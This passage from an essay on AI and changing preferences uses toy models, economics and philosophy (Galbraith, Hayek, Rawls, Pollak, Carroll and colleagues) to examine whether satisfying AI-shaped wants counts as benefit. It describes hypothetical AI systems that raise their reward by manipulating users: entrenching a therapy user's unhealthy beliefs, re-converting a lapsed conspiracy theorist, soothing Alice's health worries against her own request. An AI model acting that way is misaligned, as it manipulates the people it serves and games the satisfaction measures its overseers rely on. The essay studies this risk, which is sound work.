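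In the simplest case of freezing, the service supplies exactly what she wants (s = w), so her taste stays at 0.5 and her satisfaction stays at 1.

Now suppose easy programmes cost less to provide, and the service always includes slightly more of them than she would like. It sets s = w + 0.1, up to a maximum of 1.

| Period | Easy share she wants (w) | Easy share she gets (s) | Satisfaction by her current taste | Satisfaction by her original taste |
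|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Her satisfaction never falls below 0.9, and it begins to rise after period 40, even though by her original taste the mixture she is getting then is the worst yet. A gentler push would be even harder to notice. With s = w + 0.01, her satisfaction stays at 0.99 or above, and her taste still reaches 0.9 after 400 periods, or about thirteen months if each period is one evening.

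Like the simulations of feeds, this model assumes a rule for how tastes change and includes nothing that pulls them back. We can detect drift by judging the results by Nora's original taste. But freezing gets a perfect score by both her original taste and her later one, because neither standard accounts for the tastes she might otherwise have developed.

### Holding a person to a first preference

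A provider might try to avoid changing people by judging every outcome by the preferences those people started with. It would then gain nothing by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show why this can backfire, using the example of a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn what a user called Charlie prefers, then train the chatbot to score well by those preferences over long conversations. At the start, Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. He might have come to question them, but the chatbot is rewarded for encouraging them.

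Such a system can also reverse a change in someone's preferences. If it had met Bob after he became a conspiracy theorist, and he later happened to lose interest, its best policy would be to convert him again, even though he now objected.

In the toy model, this corresponds to fixing s at 0.5 instead of letting it follow w. Suppose a friend gets Nora interested in slow films and her w drops to 0.3. A service that follows her taste will leave w there, while one that keeps supplying the original mixture will raise it to 0.43 within ten periods.

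Asking people again from time to time what they want helps only if something besides the AI system has had a chance to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may only record the preference that the system has entrenched. After six months with a chatbot that confirms his way of thinking, Charlie will probably endorse it in the next survey, and the developers will train the next version on his answer.

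Serving a person's first preference does not always preserve it, however. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, which he finds he hates. The assistant keeps pushing because its score still depends on his earlier ambition, even though his preference has changed.

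### When a provider takes its own influence for evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from one person to a population. AI models learn what people believe, repeat it to them and make them more confident. Developers then train the next models on what these people say. The hypothesis is that this loop reduces the variety of beliefs and can eventually fix a false one in place.

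In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI adviser all estimate the same quantity. Each person makes her own imperfect measurements. At every step, the adviser combines everybody's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her opinion, so she counts her own evidence twice. The adviser then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

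Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth, however long it keeps measuring, if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, the group can get stuck on a false belief if both weights are just above 0.1. If both are 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the group finds the truth. If both are 0.2, the product is 4, and the confidence that comes from the echo roughly doubles at each step. Real measurements accumulate one at a time, so they soon count for too little to correct an early mistake.

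A billion users would not automatically meet this condition. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, and that a poll of millions may influence someone less than a talk with a few friends. Their theorem also concerns a fact, whereas there is no true value for Nora's taste in television. But the problem of double counting still applies, because a provider that has shaped her taste and then treats it as independent evidence will be too sure of what she wants.

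Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend bent downward each of the three times a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts, though one of these results depended on the measure used. They also followed the most active users individually and found that updates were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

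They describe this evidence as preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. People may have used the newer versions for different tasks. The subjects people raised in their messages to a chatbot are also only loosely related to what they want.

### What people write with AI becomes more alike

Experiments give stronger evidence that AI makes people's work more similar. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them and finds a consistent pattern in which individual pieces often become more creative while the collection becomes less varied. In one experiment, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Those without AI all came up with unique ideas, while 94% of the ideas from those using ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine of the ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

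How people use AI affects how varied their work is. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. When AI supplied the ideas, the metaphors became more alike. When people thought of their own metaphors and AI only helped explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, although the explanations became more similar in style. Independent judges rated metaphors based on AI's ideas as more creative, so each writer has a reason to use AI in the way that makes the metaphors less varied overall.

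Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar conflict in an experiment where 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Participants who had a chatbot write much of their essay took a neutral position 68.9% more often than people without AI. They thought their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them. These participants chose to rely on the chatbot this heavily, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

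A second test avoided that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had AI models revise the first drafts of essays that students had written and revised themselves in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had made small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in one direction, and sometimes altered an essay's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar.

These results fall far short of showing that wants freeze, since a person who submits a neutral essay may still have a firm opinion. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

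Variety among people is also different from change within a person. People could have different tastes that never change, or a whole population could move together from one fashion to the next. To detect freezing, researchers would have to follow individuals and see whether their tastes stop developing.

One small, early study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), comes closer. Some of its 61 students used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days and then worked without it. Their performance returned to its earlier level, but their ideas were still unusually similar 30 days later. This resembles Bowles's test because the effect outlasted the tool, but the study concerns the ideas people produce, not their preferences. Youngblood and colleagues, reviewing the evidence more than two years later, still find that nearly all of it comes from individuals or pairs using a single tool.

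### How a cheap supply becomes a taste

Wants can drift toward what is easiest to supply even if no provider sets out to change anyone. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, the economists Albert and Hahnel argue that rational people will cultivate a taste for whatever they expect to be cheap and plentiful.

They start from the idea that an activity both satisfies present preferences and develops later ones. Music lessons may be pleasant today, and they also make concerts more enjoyable for years. Someone deciding whether to take lessons should therefore consider what concerts will cost. If concerts will be expensive, she will get more out of life by developing a taste for something cheaper.

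Problems arise when the price is wrong. Albert and Hahnel model an economy with a single bias, in which buyers of one good pay more than it costs society to supply it. Standard theory already predicts that people will buy too little of it. Suppose Nora would go to ten concerts a year at the right price, and seven at the inflated price if her taste stayed the same. The inflated price also leads her to give up her music lessons, so her taste for concerts fades and she goes to only four. Organisers respond to the lower demand by putting on fewer concerts.

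Albert and Hahnel prove that in their model the misallocation is larger than standard theory predicts, and that it grows over time because people adjust their tastes further when they have longer to do so. They call the process "self-warping", although each person is doing the best she can in the circumstances. It also tends to go unnoticed, because people who adjusted unconsciously, or who have forgotten that they did, see only that they are getting what they want. An economist who judges the outcome by their present preferences will reach the same conclusion.

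The same book contains a result that limits the argument. If prices reflect true costs and people foresee how their choices will shape their tastes, changeable tastes create no inefficiency. So if AI makes easy programmes cheap because they take fewer resources, Nora may be adapting sensibly when she comes to like them. The argument applies when something skews the supply, as when advertisers pay for one kind of programme and viewers pay the full cost of another.

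The assumption of perfect foresight is unrealistic. People who cannot predict their future tastes will not cultivate them as deliberately as the theorem requires, but habit could still move them toward the cheap option. Without foresight, correct prices also no longer guarantee good results.

AI has changed what is easy to supply. Youngblood and colleagues cite research finding that books written with AI assistance grew from almost none of new releases in 2022 to more than half in 2025. Average quality fell, but there were more moderately good books, and the estimated benefit to readers, judged by their current tastes, rose by about 7%.

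Artbreeder, a site where people use AI to remix earlier images, shows a hint of drift. Across 130,882 chains of remixes, users tended to build on simpler and less novel images, even though novel ones led to more popular remixes, and the chains drifted toward a few common themes. Youngblood and colleagues attribute this both to the image generator, which made some images easier to reach, and to users' choices among them. The study does not show that the users' own tastes changed.

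The best evidence that people come to prefer what is easy to supply comes from research on food, not AI. Atkin (2012), in *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India*, studied food in 77 Indian regions. In his model, parents buy what is cheap locally, and children grow up preferring what they ate. The survey data fit this model. Where a food had been relatively expensive in the past, people later had less taste for it, even after he allowed for current prices. In the late 1980s, households in rice-growing West Bengal spent 48% of their food budget on rice and 5% on wheat. In Rajasthan, where wheat grows better, they spent 1% on rice and 30% on wheat, although prices in the two states were similar.

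These tastes reduced the calories households got for their money. The average household in West Bengal would have obtained 23% more calories if it had divided its spending on the two grains as households in Rajasthan did. About half of West Bengal's young children were underweight at the time. Atkin's evidence concerns tastes for food that form across generations, so we cannot infer from it how fast a taste for easy entertainment would form, or whether it would form in the same way.

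### What might resist

Boredom should make it harder for tastes to freeze, because people who tire of something look for something else. The evidence that they do tire is modest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, liking for warm chatbots fell slightly. Boredom does less to prevent drift, since easy things come in many varieties. Nora can get sick of one reality show and start another. In Atkin's model, a strong local taste develops even though the first generation has no favourite grain and likes a varied diet.

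Rival providers could help if they offered something different. In the toy model, a competitor that matched Nora's taste exactly would give her a satisfaction of 1 instead of 0.9, so she ought to switch. Switching would stop the drift but freeze her taste as it was at that point. A provider that introduced her to programmes she did not yet like would satisfy her less at first and might lose her.

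Existing AI models may also be too similar for switching between them to matter much. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. In Abdulhai and colleagues' editing test, models from the same three companies all pushed essays in a similar direction.

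Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the claim that AI models have converged into a "hivemind". Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, there were many less common metaphors, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. The research they criticise also didn't collect answers from people, who might favour comparing time to a river too. Youngblood and colleagues add that combining models from different companies in one network brought some benefit. Rival models can therefore add variety, but nobody has shown that competition keeps people's tastes developing.

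**Other people** are the source of variety with the best experimental support, at least for creative work. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI models, or both passed stories along and rewrote them. The AI-only stories were the most varied at first but became more alike. Stories from the mixed networks became more varied over time and ended up the most varied of the three groups.

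Reviewers disagree about why. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) attributes the result to people adding novelty while AI preserves continuity, whereas Youngblood and colleagues say people preserved the stories and AI discarded much of them. AI does not seem able to take over the human role by imitating a crowd. Dong and Yakura had models write metaphors while simulating each participant, and the best simulation produced about 75% as much variety as people working without AI.

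Friends would do less to prevent drift if they all used the same service. In the toy model, pulling Nora toward the group's average taste makes no difference when everyone's taste is moving at the same speed. Human groups also narrow their choices without AI. In the board game Go, the variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s and was declining long before AI could beat the best players. Status can work against the drift toward what is easy to supply, since some people want things more when they are expensive. Albert and Hahnel mention this as a force opposite to the one they describe, and it might make demanding or handmade things more attractive as easy ones became common.

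**Generational change** can slowly undo old tastes. In an earlier version of his paper, Atkin found that people who had moved between Indian states got fewer calories for their money than similar households, and that this difference disappeared only two generations after the move, as tastes adjusted to local prices. This is evidence against permanent freezing and for drift, because the new tastes followed the new supply. In the toy model, children would reset the process if they started at 0.5 and continue it if they started at their parents' 0.9.

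New generations can also inherit useful things from AI. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which three AI agents introduced a problem-solving strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone. The strategy spread, then lasted through four generations of participants without any AI. The experiment concerned a skill rather than a preference, but it shows that AI can widen what people pass on as well as narrow it.

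Biological needs are the most stable of these forces, but they don't determine exactly what people want. Albert and Hahnel distinguish needs that everyone shares, such as food, affection and self-esteem, from the particular wants through which people express them. Hunger makes people want food, but not specifically rice or wheat. According to MIT News, an official inquiry found that even during the Bengal famine of 1943, people used to rice were less willing to eat wheat.

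A need can still limit how far a taste drifts. If Nora's taste also moves 5% of the way back toward 0.5 in each period, it stops drifting at 0.7 instead of continuing toward 1. The need for sleep probably limits drift in this way, since a person can learn to stay up later but not to do without sleep. The need for company may be just as stable, but a person could try to meet it with friends or with an AI companion, and the need alone does not determine which they will come to prefer.

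## Does satisfying a want count for anything if the provider created it?

Suppose that after a few years Nora really does prefer easy programmes, and every evening her assistant gives her what she wants. Economists argued about cases like this long before AI, when advertising was suspected of creating the wants.

### Galbraith's demons

In the 1950s economists often defended ever-growing production by arguing that people's wants stay urgent however rich they become. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) admitted that nobody could disprove this directly, since nobody can say for sure that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbour's new car. He objected instead to where the wants came from: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

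Galbraith asked readers to imagine a man attacked every morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots or orange squash the next. If the demons come on their own, he argued, we should applaud the effort to find the man these goods. But if the man cultivated the demons himself, and each attempt to satisfy them stirs them to greater effort, he might wonder "if the solution lay with more goods or fewer demons".

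The man may want the silk shirt just as badly in both versions. Galbraith objects only when the process that satisfies a want also creates it. Otherwise, he accepts that a society can have an admirable case for satisfying wants with "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins". The process can create wants passively, as when one man's purchase makes his neighbour want the same thing, or actively through advertising, on which American companies spent about $110 billion in 1987. Galbraith formally concludes only that we can no longer assume welfare is higher when production is higher, because it may be the same.

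Galbraith mixes this argument with two weaker ones. He writes that urgent wants must be "original" with the person, but he would support satisfying a passion instilled by demons, which is hardly original. He also argues that wants can't be very urgent if advertising can create them, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. But a smoker's craving is urgent even though he had to acquire it.

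### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people would not have most of their wants if others did not supply the goods, but denied that this made the wants unimportant. He wrote that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from other people. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and employ writers to help. If wants created by their suppliers don't count, then neither does the love of poetry these pupils acquire.

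Hayek also accused Galbraith of using vague words. Galbraith wrote that wants are "dependent on" production or are its "fruits", which is true of nearly everything people want. But his conclusion requires the much stronger claim that a particular producer can deliberately determine what particular consumers want. Hayek replied that every producer tries to do this, but so do its rivals, and their uncoordinated efforts are only one influence among many. The consumer can still choose between their offers. Even if only one producer could reach her, the example of other people would soon outweigh its pressure. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could determine wants.

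The history of the car industry supports Hayek here. According to Econlib's biography of Galbraith, he claimed in 1967 that General Motors was so large that its designs set fashion rather than followed it. The company then had about half of the American market, but by 2005 its share had fallen by more than half.

Hayek's argument about literature refutes the idea that created wants are worthless, but it is less effective against Galbraith's claim about justification. Most people think schools are right to teach poetry, but not merely because pupils who have learned to like poems are pleased to get them. Pupils would also be pleased if a school taught them to love slot machines and then installed some. To distinguish the two schools, we need a reason to think that a taste for poetry is good for the pupils. So satisfying a created want can be valuable, but that doesn't show that creating the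 want was a good idea.

### An adviser with few rivals

Hayek was thinking of companies that sell detergent or cars, and some of his premises are weaker for an AI assistant. His consumer could look over all the rival offers, whereas Nora sees only the few titles her assistant picks. Competition between film studios does not restore that choice, because the assistant determines which of their films reach her. Competition between assistants might, if they differ enough. But Ruan cites research on how economies of scale in building AI can concentrate market power, which would leave her fewer assistants to choose from.

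The example of other people protects Nora better. That protection weakens if her friends rely on the same assistant, or if she starts asking the assistant what she used to ask her friends, as the flattering chatbot encouraged people to do.

Although the evidence suggests that a provider can strongly influence wants, nobody has shown that AI can determine them in Hayek's sense. In the book experiment, many readers resisted the chatbots' sales pitch, and some later traded their book for a dollar. Most of AI's effect on political opinions faded within months.

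Hayek's threshold is too high if we want to know what we can infer from a satisfied want. A provider that is partly responsible for a want deserves less credit for satisfying it than one that found the want already there, and the credit should shrink as the provider's influence grows. It also makes little difference whether the influence was deliberate. Someone whose bathroom scale reads five kilos too low will be wrong about her weight whether a friend tampered with it or the spring wore out.

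### Two outcomes and two sets of tastes

The difficulty doesn't depend on AI or advertising. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, give the example of a planner who could design a new urban district around electric cars or around walking and public transport. Studies suggest that people who move from a city with good public transport to one that depends on cars tend to own fewer cars there, so where they lived before has affected what they want. Each design would therefore tend to produce residents who like it.

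Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that the two designs would turn out like this:

| | Scored by people used to cars | Scored by people used to trams |
|---|---|---|
| Life in the car district | 8 | 4 |
| Life in the tram district | 4 | 8 |

Whichever district the planner builds, its residents will give it an 8. If she only wants to satisfy the people who will live there, she has no reason to choose one over the other. A survey ten years later won't help, because the residents will favour whatever she built. As Mattauch and Hepburn put it, policies that shape preferences also "shape the scale by which they are to be evaluated". Leaving the district as it is doesn't avoid the problem, since the existing streets shape people's preferences too.

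A second set of scores produces a verdict, but a bad one. One assistant chooses programmes carefully, and its viewers remain exacting. Another chooses carelessly, and its viewers become easy to please:

| | Scored by exacting viewers | Scored by easily pleased viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully chosen programmes | 7 | 10 |
| Carelessly chosen programmes | 3 | 9 |

The careful assistant scores 7 and the careless one scores 9. Anyone who compares them by user satisfaction will pick the careless assistant, even though both kinds of viewer would prefer the carefully chosen programmes. This is the influence incentive again, since a provider that starts with exacting viewers and careless choices gains four points by choosing better and six by making the viewers easier to please.

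An economist who, like Pareto, accepts only rankings might object that we can't compare a 7 from one set of tastes with a 9 from another. This avoids the bad verdict but leaves us with none, since no single ranking includes both the careful assistant's viewers and the careless one's. So preference satisfaction either can't settle cases in which the options produce different people, or it counts making people easier to satisfy as an improvement.

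Being easily pleased is not bad in itself, and many people would like to be more easily pleased. The problem is that the careless assistant gets its 9 without improving what it supplies.

### Institutions that shape the people who judge them

The political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between want-regarding and ideal-regarding principles (*Political Argument*, 1965) helps to explain what has gone wrong. A *want-regarding* principle takes people's wants as given, so all that matters is how far they are satisfied and whose they are. Under an *ideal-regarding* principle, it also matters which wants people have. Preference satisfaction is want-regarding, which accounts for much of its political appeal.

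But the planner cannot take the residents' wants as given, since they will depend on what she builds. She could appeal to an ideal, such as that walking is good for people. Or she could adopt a rule about whose wants count, such as those of current residents, but she would need a reason for the rule other than the wants themselves. Barry suspected that many people accept want-regarding principles in the abstract but far fewer would accept their implications in every case.

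John Rawls faced the same problem at the scale of a whole society. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) writes that an economic system satisfies existing wants but is also "a way of creating and fashioning wants in the future". A theory of justice that relied on those wants would tend to favor whichever system had produced them. Rawls therefore looks for principles that people would choose without knowing their social position or what they want. They would know only that they want "primary goods", such as liberty and income, which are useful whatever else a person wants.

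Rawls also gives an example that shows why later satisfaction is not enough. Two people hold different religious beliefs, and some psychological process could convert each of them to the other's view against their wishes. Both would then hold their new beliefs sincerely. Someone who counted only satisfied believers would find the same number afterwards, one of each kind, and could object only to the unpleasantness of the process. Rawls says that we still may not do it, and that the prospect of later consent cannot license "assaults on one's convictions and character". A provider could not defend itself against the same charge by pointing to its users' ratings after the change.

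Rawls's alternative, primary goods, works better for constitutions than for television. Nora has the same income and legal liberties whether her assistant is careful or careless, so primary goods provide little basis for preferring one kind of assistant to the other. They would matter more if the provider made it hard for her to leave or influenced how she voted.

### Does welfare economics survive?

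Welfare economics evaluates outcomes, usually by how well they satisfy people's preferences. The economists Robert Pollak and Herbert Gintis, whom Albert and Hahnel quote at length, agreed that preferences that depend on the economy are a problem for welfare economics, but disagreed about how serious a problem.

Pollak was responding to a test that Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1971. Under this test, a person is better off in a new situation if she can reach it through a series of steps, each of which she would welcome at the time. Pollak's counterexample was a man who would rather not smoke at all than smoke three packs a day, but would happily smoke half a pack. Once used to half a pack, he would rather smoke a full one than stay at half, and so on up to three. He welcomes every step, so he passes the test, but Pollak was unwilling to call him better off. His willingness to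 take the steps shows only that he doesn't understand how habits form. A feed that changed someone's tastes slightly each month could pass the test in the same way.

Pollak saw that this threatened the usual reading of the First Welfare Theorem, which is that competitive markets give people what they want as far as possible. He wrote that if tastes are malleable enough, the result may hold simply because "people come to want what they get".

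Pollak traced the problem to the difference between two kinds of preference. A *conditional* preference ranks options for a person with a particular past, as when Nora, after a year of reality shows, ranks tonight's programmes. An *unconditional* preference ranks whole situations, including the tastes that go with them. Nora needs one to rank a year of reality shows against a year of documentaries, taking into account the tastes each would give her. Evaluating welfare requires unconditional preferences, but market choices reveal only conditional ones, as do viewing records, however many a provider collects. He concluded that economists could say very little about welfare when tastes change.

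Gintis thought the theory needed rebuilding. He argued that an economy helps to form the wants and habits it needs people to have, so justifying it by how well it satisfies those wants makes "an arbitrary cut in a system of causal linkages". He asked how Alcoholics Anonymous differed in principle from a steel plant, since people use both to do what they could not do alone, whether that is changing themselves or making things. Economists who judge institutions only by the goods they deliver leave out the changes people want to make in themselves. Albert and Hahnel further conclude that a close match between wants and supplies may be a sign that an economy is stable rather than good, because people may have adjusted their wants to fit what is supplied.

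Albert and Hahnel agree with Gintis that the traditional theory needs rebuilding, but object to his suggestion that psychological testing might one day identify a person's goals for her own development better than she could. They reply that the theory's best feature is its respect for people's right to choose what kind of person to become, and that economists should be very wary of giving this up.

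Pollak and his critics disagree largely because they make different assumptions about foresight. Pollak's smoker does not foresee how smoking now will change his tastes later. Pollak admitted that if people did recognise such effects, it would be right to judge by their preferences over the whole course of events, and Albert and Hahnel build their theory on that case. Real people fall somewhere in between. Participants in the social media experiment predicted their habits quite accurately but mostly failed to act on those predictions in advance.

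An AI provider may foresee much more than the person does. It has records of many users who started out with tastes like Nora's, while she has only her own experience. It could show her what those users were watching two years later and how they felt about it, then ask which course she would prefer. That would be a fair attempt to learn her unconditional preference, although she would be answering before her tastes changed and might disagree afterward.

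### Can satisfaction justify recommender systems?

The philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, observe that researchers commonly describe recommender systems as estimating users' preferences to recommend items that are good for them. This description also offers a moral justification for the systems, that they do good by satisfying preferences. Khosrowi and Beck find this justification "severely undertheorized and defective" because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They say researchers instead appeal loosely to economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore question whether recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

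They sketch a research programme to supply the missing theory, and they do not conclude that recommenders are harmful or impossible to justify. But developers who want to defend a recommender now need to show more than that its predictions are accurate. Suppose the system predicts that Nora will like reality shows and fills her evenings with them, and she comes to like them. The prediction was correct, but if the system had predicted that she would like documentaries and shown her those, that prediction might have come true too.

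Some recommender researchers share part of this criticism. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which concerns suggestions about where to go and what to do, accepts that people's choices are an imperfect guide to their welfare and that feedback loops may amplify the errors. Two people who visit the same places may feel very differently about the journey, so a system that treats them alike may suggest trips that one of them won't think worth the travel. The paper proposes estimating each user's net utility before making a suggestion. This should help with mistakes about what people want now. But if the suggestions change how much someone enjoys an outing or minds a journey, they also change her net utility, and the developers face the planner's problem again.

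### What satisfaction can still measure

One defence of preference satisfaction comes from an image Galbraith used to mock his opponents. In it, a humanitarian raises money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is keeping them full by knocking over pedestrians with his car. The humanitarian is foolish, but the pedestrians do need the beds. Similarly, once Nora badly wants the next episode, it may be better for her to get it than to go without, whoever caused the want. Satisfaction still measures how much frustration was relieved, but the provider deserves no more credit for it than the doctor does for treating the people he hit.

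Suppose an unsatisfied want lowers Nora's welfare by five points, and satisfying it only restores those points. If a provider creates the want and always satisfies it, she ends up no better or worse off, which is Galbraith's "it may be the same". If the provider satisfies it only four times in five, she is one point worse off on average, while the provider records an 80% success rate.

*Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991), a reply to a later essay of Barry's on preference change, defends preference utilitarianism in a related way. It agrees that maximising want-satisfaction for its own sake is unattractive, because this treats wants as having moral claims apart from the people who have them. It argues that preference utilitarians should care about how people's lives go, and compares instilling a new preference with giving birth to a new person. On this view, giving Nora ten new wants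 and satisfying them all is a gain only if her life goes better.

Hayek's pupils show the limits of counting only frustration. If satisfying a want only makes up for the frustration of having it, a child who learns to love novels and gets plenty of them is no better off than one who never learned to read for pleasure. Few parents or teachers would believe that. Satisfying some created wants does more than make up for the frustration they cause, but to identify those wants we have to know what satisfying them adds to a life, not just that they were satisfied.

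A different defence is that tastes often agree where it matters. Both kinds of viewer in the second table prefer carefully chosen programmes. Judged by either set of tastes, the careful assistant is better, so we can favour it without deciding which viewers to listen to. A person with a broken leg wants a doctor to set it properly, whatever her taste in programmes. Much of what people ask of AI is probably like this, including working code and correct medical information. Preference satisfaction also remains a reasonable guide over periods too short for tastes to change much. Mattauch and Hepburn expect tastes to change slowly across a whole population, which is why they think the problem matters so much for climate policy, where planners look decades ahead. An individual's tastes can change faster, as the month-long trial of warm chatbots suggests.

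Preference satisfaction can also serve as one measure among several. If preferences are only evidence of welfare, as Hausman and McPherson hold, a provider's influence makes that evidence less reliable but not necessarily useless, and we can look for other evidence. Mattauch and Hepburn compare the main alternatives. If we measure welfare by something like happiness, a change in tastes is one more effect of a policy and doesn't change the standard for judging it. But people can adapt to severe deprivation and report that they are content, and many want things besides happiness. Amartya Sen proposed looking at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Someone then has to decide how much each capability matters, and if they base that on people's own preferences, the original difficulty returns. Mattauch and Hepburn lean towards measures such as happiness, or towards deeper preferences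 for things like comfort and security, which should change more slowly than a taste for cars.

Ruan proposes keeping prices and profits as partial signals, but adding measures of health, relationships, and people's ability to refuse a service, leave it or revise their own aims. A gain on one measure could not make up for a loss that left another below its minimum level, so more entertainment could not compensate for a collapse in people's health or autonomy. Ruan wants the people affected to help choose the measures and their weights. This partly addresses the worry about paternalism, but a provider may have shaped their views too.

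Some measures are harder than others for a provider to distort. Hours of sleep are one example, because an assistant can make Nora sleep less but can't change how long an hour is. It would make sense to compare her ratings with how much she sleeps, how often she sees friends and whether she can still follow a three-hour film. If her ratings rose while all of these got worse, we would have good reason to suspect that her standard had changed. Someone would still have to judge whether the shows were worth the lost sleep, and Nora's own answer might be different in January than in December.

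## Whose preferences should count when preferences change: past, present or future?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food. The assistant has to override either the preference she had when she made the rule or the one she has now.

Carroll and colleagues, who invented the case, also describe a more troubling version. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health earns higher scores than continually encouraging her to eat well. It would then ignore her original request and support her bad diet. Alice would end up truly satisfied, although the Alice who asked for help might have been horrified.

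One way to keep preference satisfaction as a standard is to decide in advance whether to judge by the preferences a person starts with, the ones she ends with, or some mixture.

### A test case: Nora's flat

Suppose Nora wants to leave her small flat for a larger one, and has spent six years saving for the deposit. Her assistant can help her find one. It can also use their evening conversations to talk up the small flat until she is content with it, or it can stay out of the matter. These are invented scores out of 10 for each year of the result:

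| What the assistant does | Score by her present taste | Score by the contented taste |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her move | 7 | 5 |
| Makes her content | 2 | 9 |
| Does nothing | 4 | 8 |

Judged by her present taste, being talked out of moving is even worse than staying put. If she had the contented taste, she would see a larger flat as more rent or interest for rooms she doesn't need. Suppose that making her content takes a year, and that her taste won't change if the assistant helps her move or does nothing.

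In the earlier example of careful and careless programmes, both kinds of viewer preferred the careful ones. Here, the best result depends on which taste we use to judge, so we have to choose between the two tastes or find a way to combine them.

### Eight rules for choosing the judge

Carroll and colleagues use their model of a person whose scores can change to compare eight objectives that developers could give a system. They assume the developers know every set of preferences the person could come to have, so none of the problems below comes from ignorance about the user.

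**Real-time reward** scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This is appealing because she is the one living through it. But as we saw with Bob, the system can increase its reward by changing someone so that they give higher scores. Over ten years, making Nora content scores 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 points, while helping her move scores 70.

**Final reward** scores everything by the preferences a person has at the end, which seems sensible because people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives a system even more freedom to change people than real-time reward does, because their earlier objections don't count. Over a single step, real-time reward gave the system no reason to convert Bob, but final reward does, because it scores the conversion by the preferences Bob has afterward.

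**Initial reward** uses the preferences a person starts with, so the system gains nothing by giving her new ones. This can keep a person's preferences from changing, but it can also push Derek, the would-be poet, into a life he turns out to hate. As a poet he scores every further step at −10, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the assistant's score would be the same however miserable he was.

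The original case, in *Reasons and Persons*, comes from Parfit's (1984) own life. He wanted to be a poet from the age of 7 until the wish lapsed when he was 24. In the AI version, fulfilling the ambition turns Derek against it.

**Natural-shift reward** uses the preferences a person would have had at each moment if the system had never existed. This allows for the ways people change on their own. But Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so it still steers him into poetry. The rule also gives a system no credit for helping people develop better preferences, which is much of what we want from a tutor or a therapist.

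**Constrained real-time reward** forbids the system from changing how a person's preferences develop, and maximises real-time reward within that limit. In most of the paper's examples, the system therefore does nothing. The rule permits helping Nora only because the example assumes that moving house wouldn't affect her taste. A real move probably would, and the rule would then forbid helping her.

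**Myopic reward** counts only the current step, so the system gains nothing by changing people now to earn more reward later. The system still shows people clickbait, which changes them as a side effect. If a step lasts a year, the system helps Nora move, because that wins by 7 points to 2. If a step lasts one evening, a pleasant chat about what is nice about her flat might easily score higher than two hours of property listings.

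**Privileged reward** treats one set of preferences as the correct one, such as those Nora would have if she knew more and thought more clearly. This works well if the choice is right, but somebody has to make it without being able to ask Nora what she would want if she were perfectly informed. Derek's case is also a problem for this approach, because even if his ambition were the correct standard, serving it would turn him into someone who rejects it.

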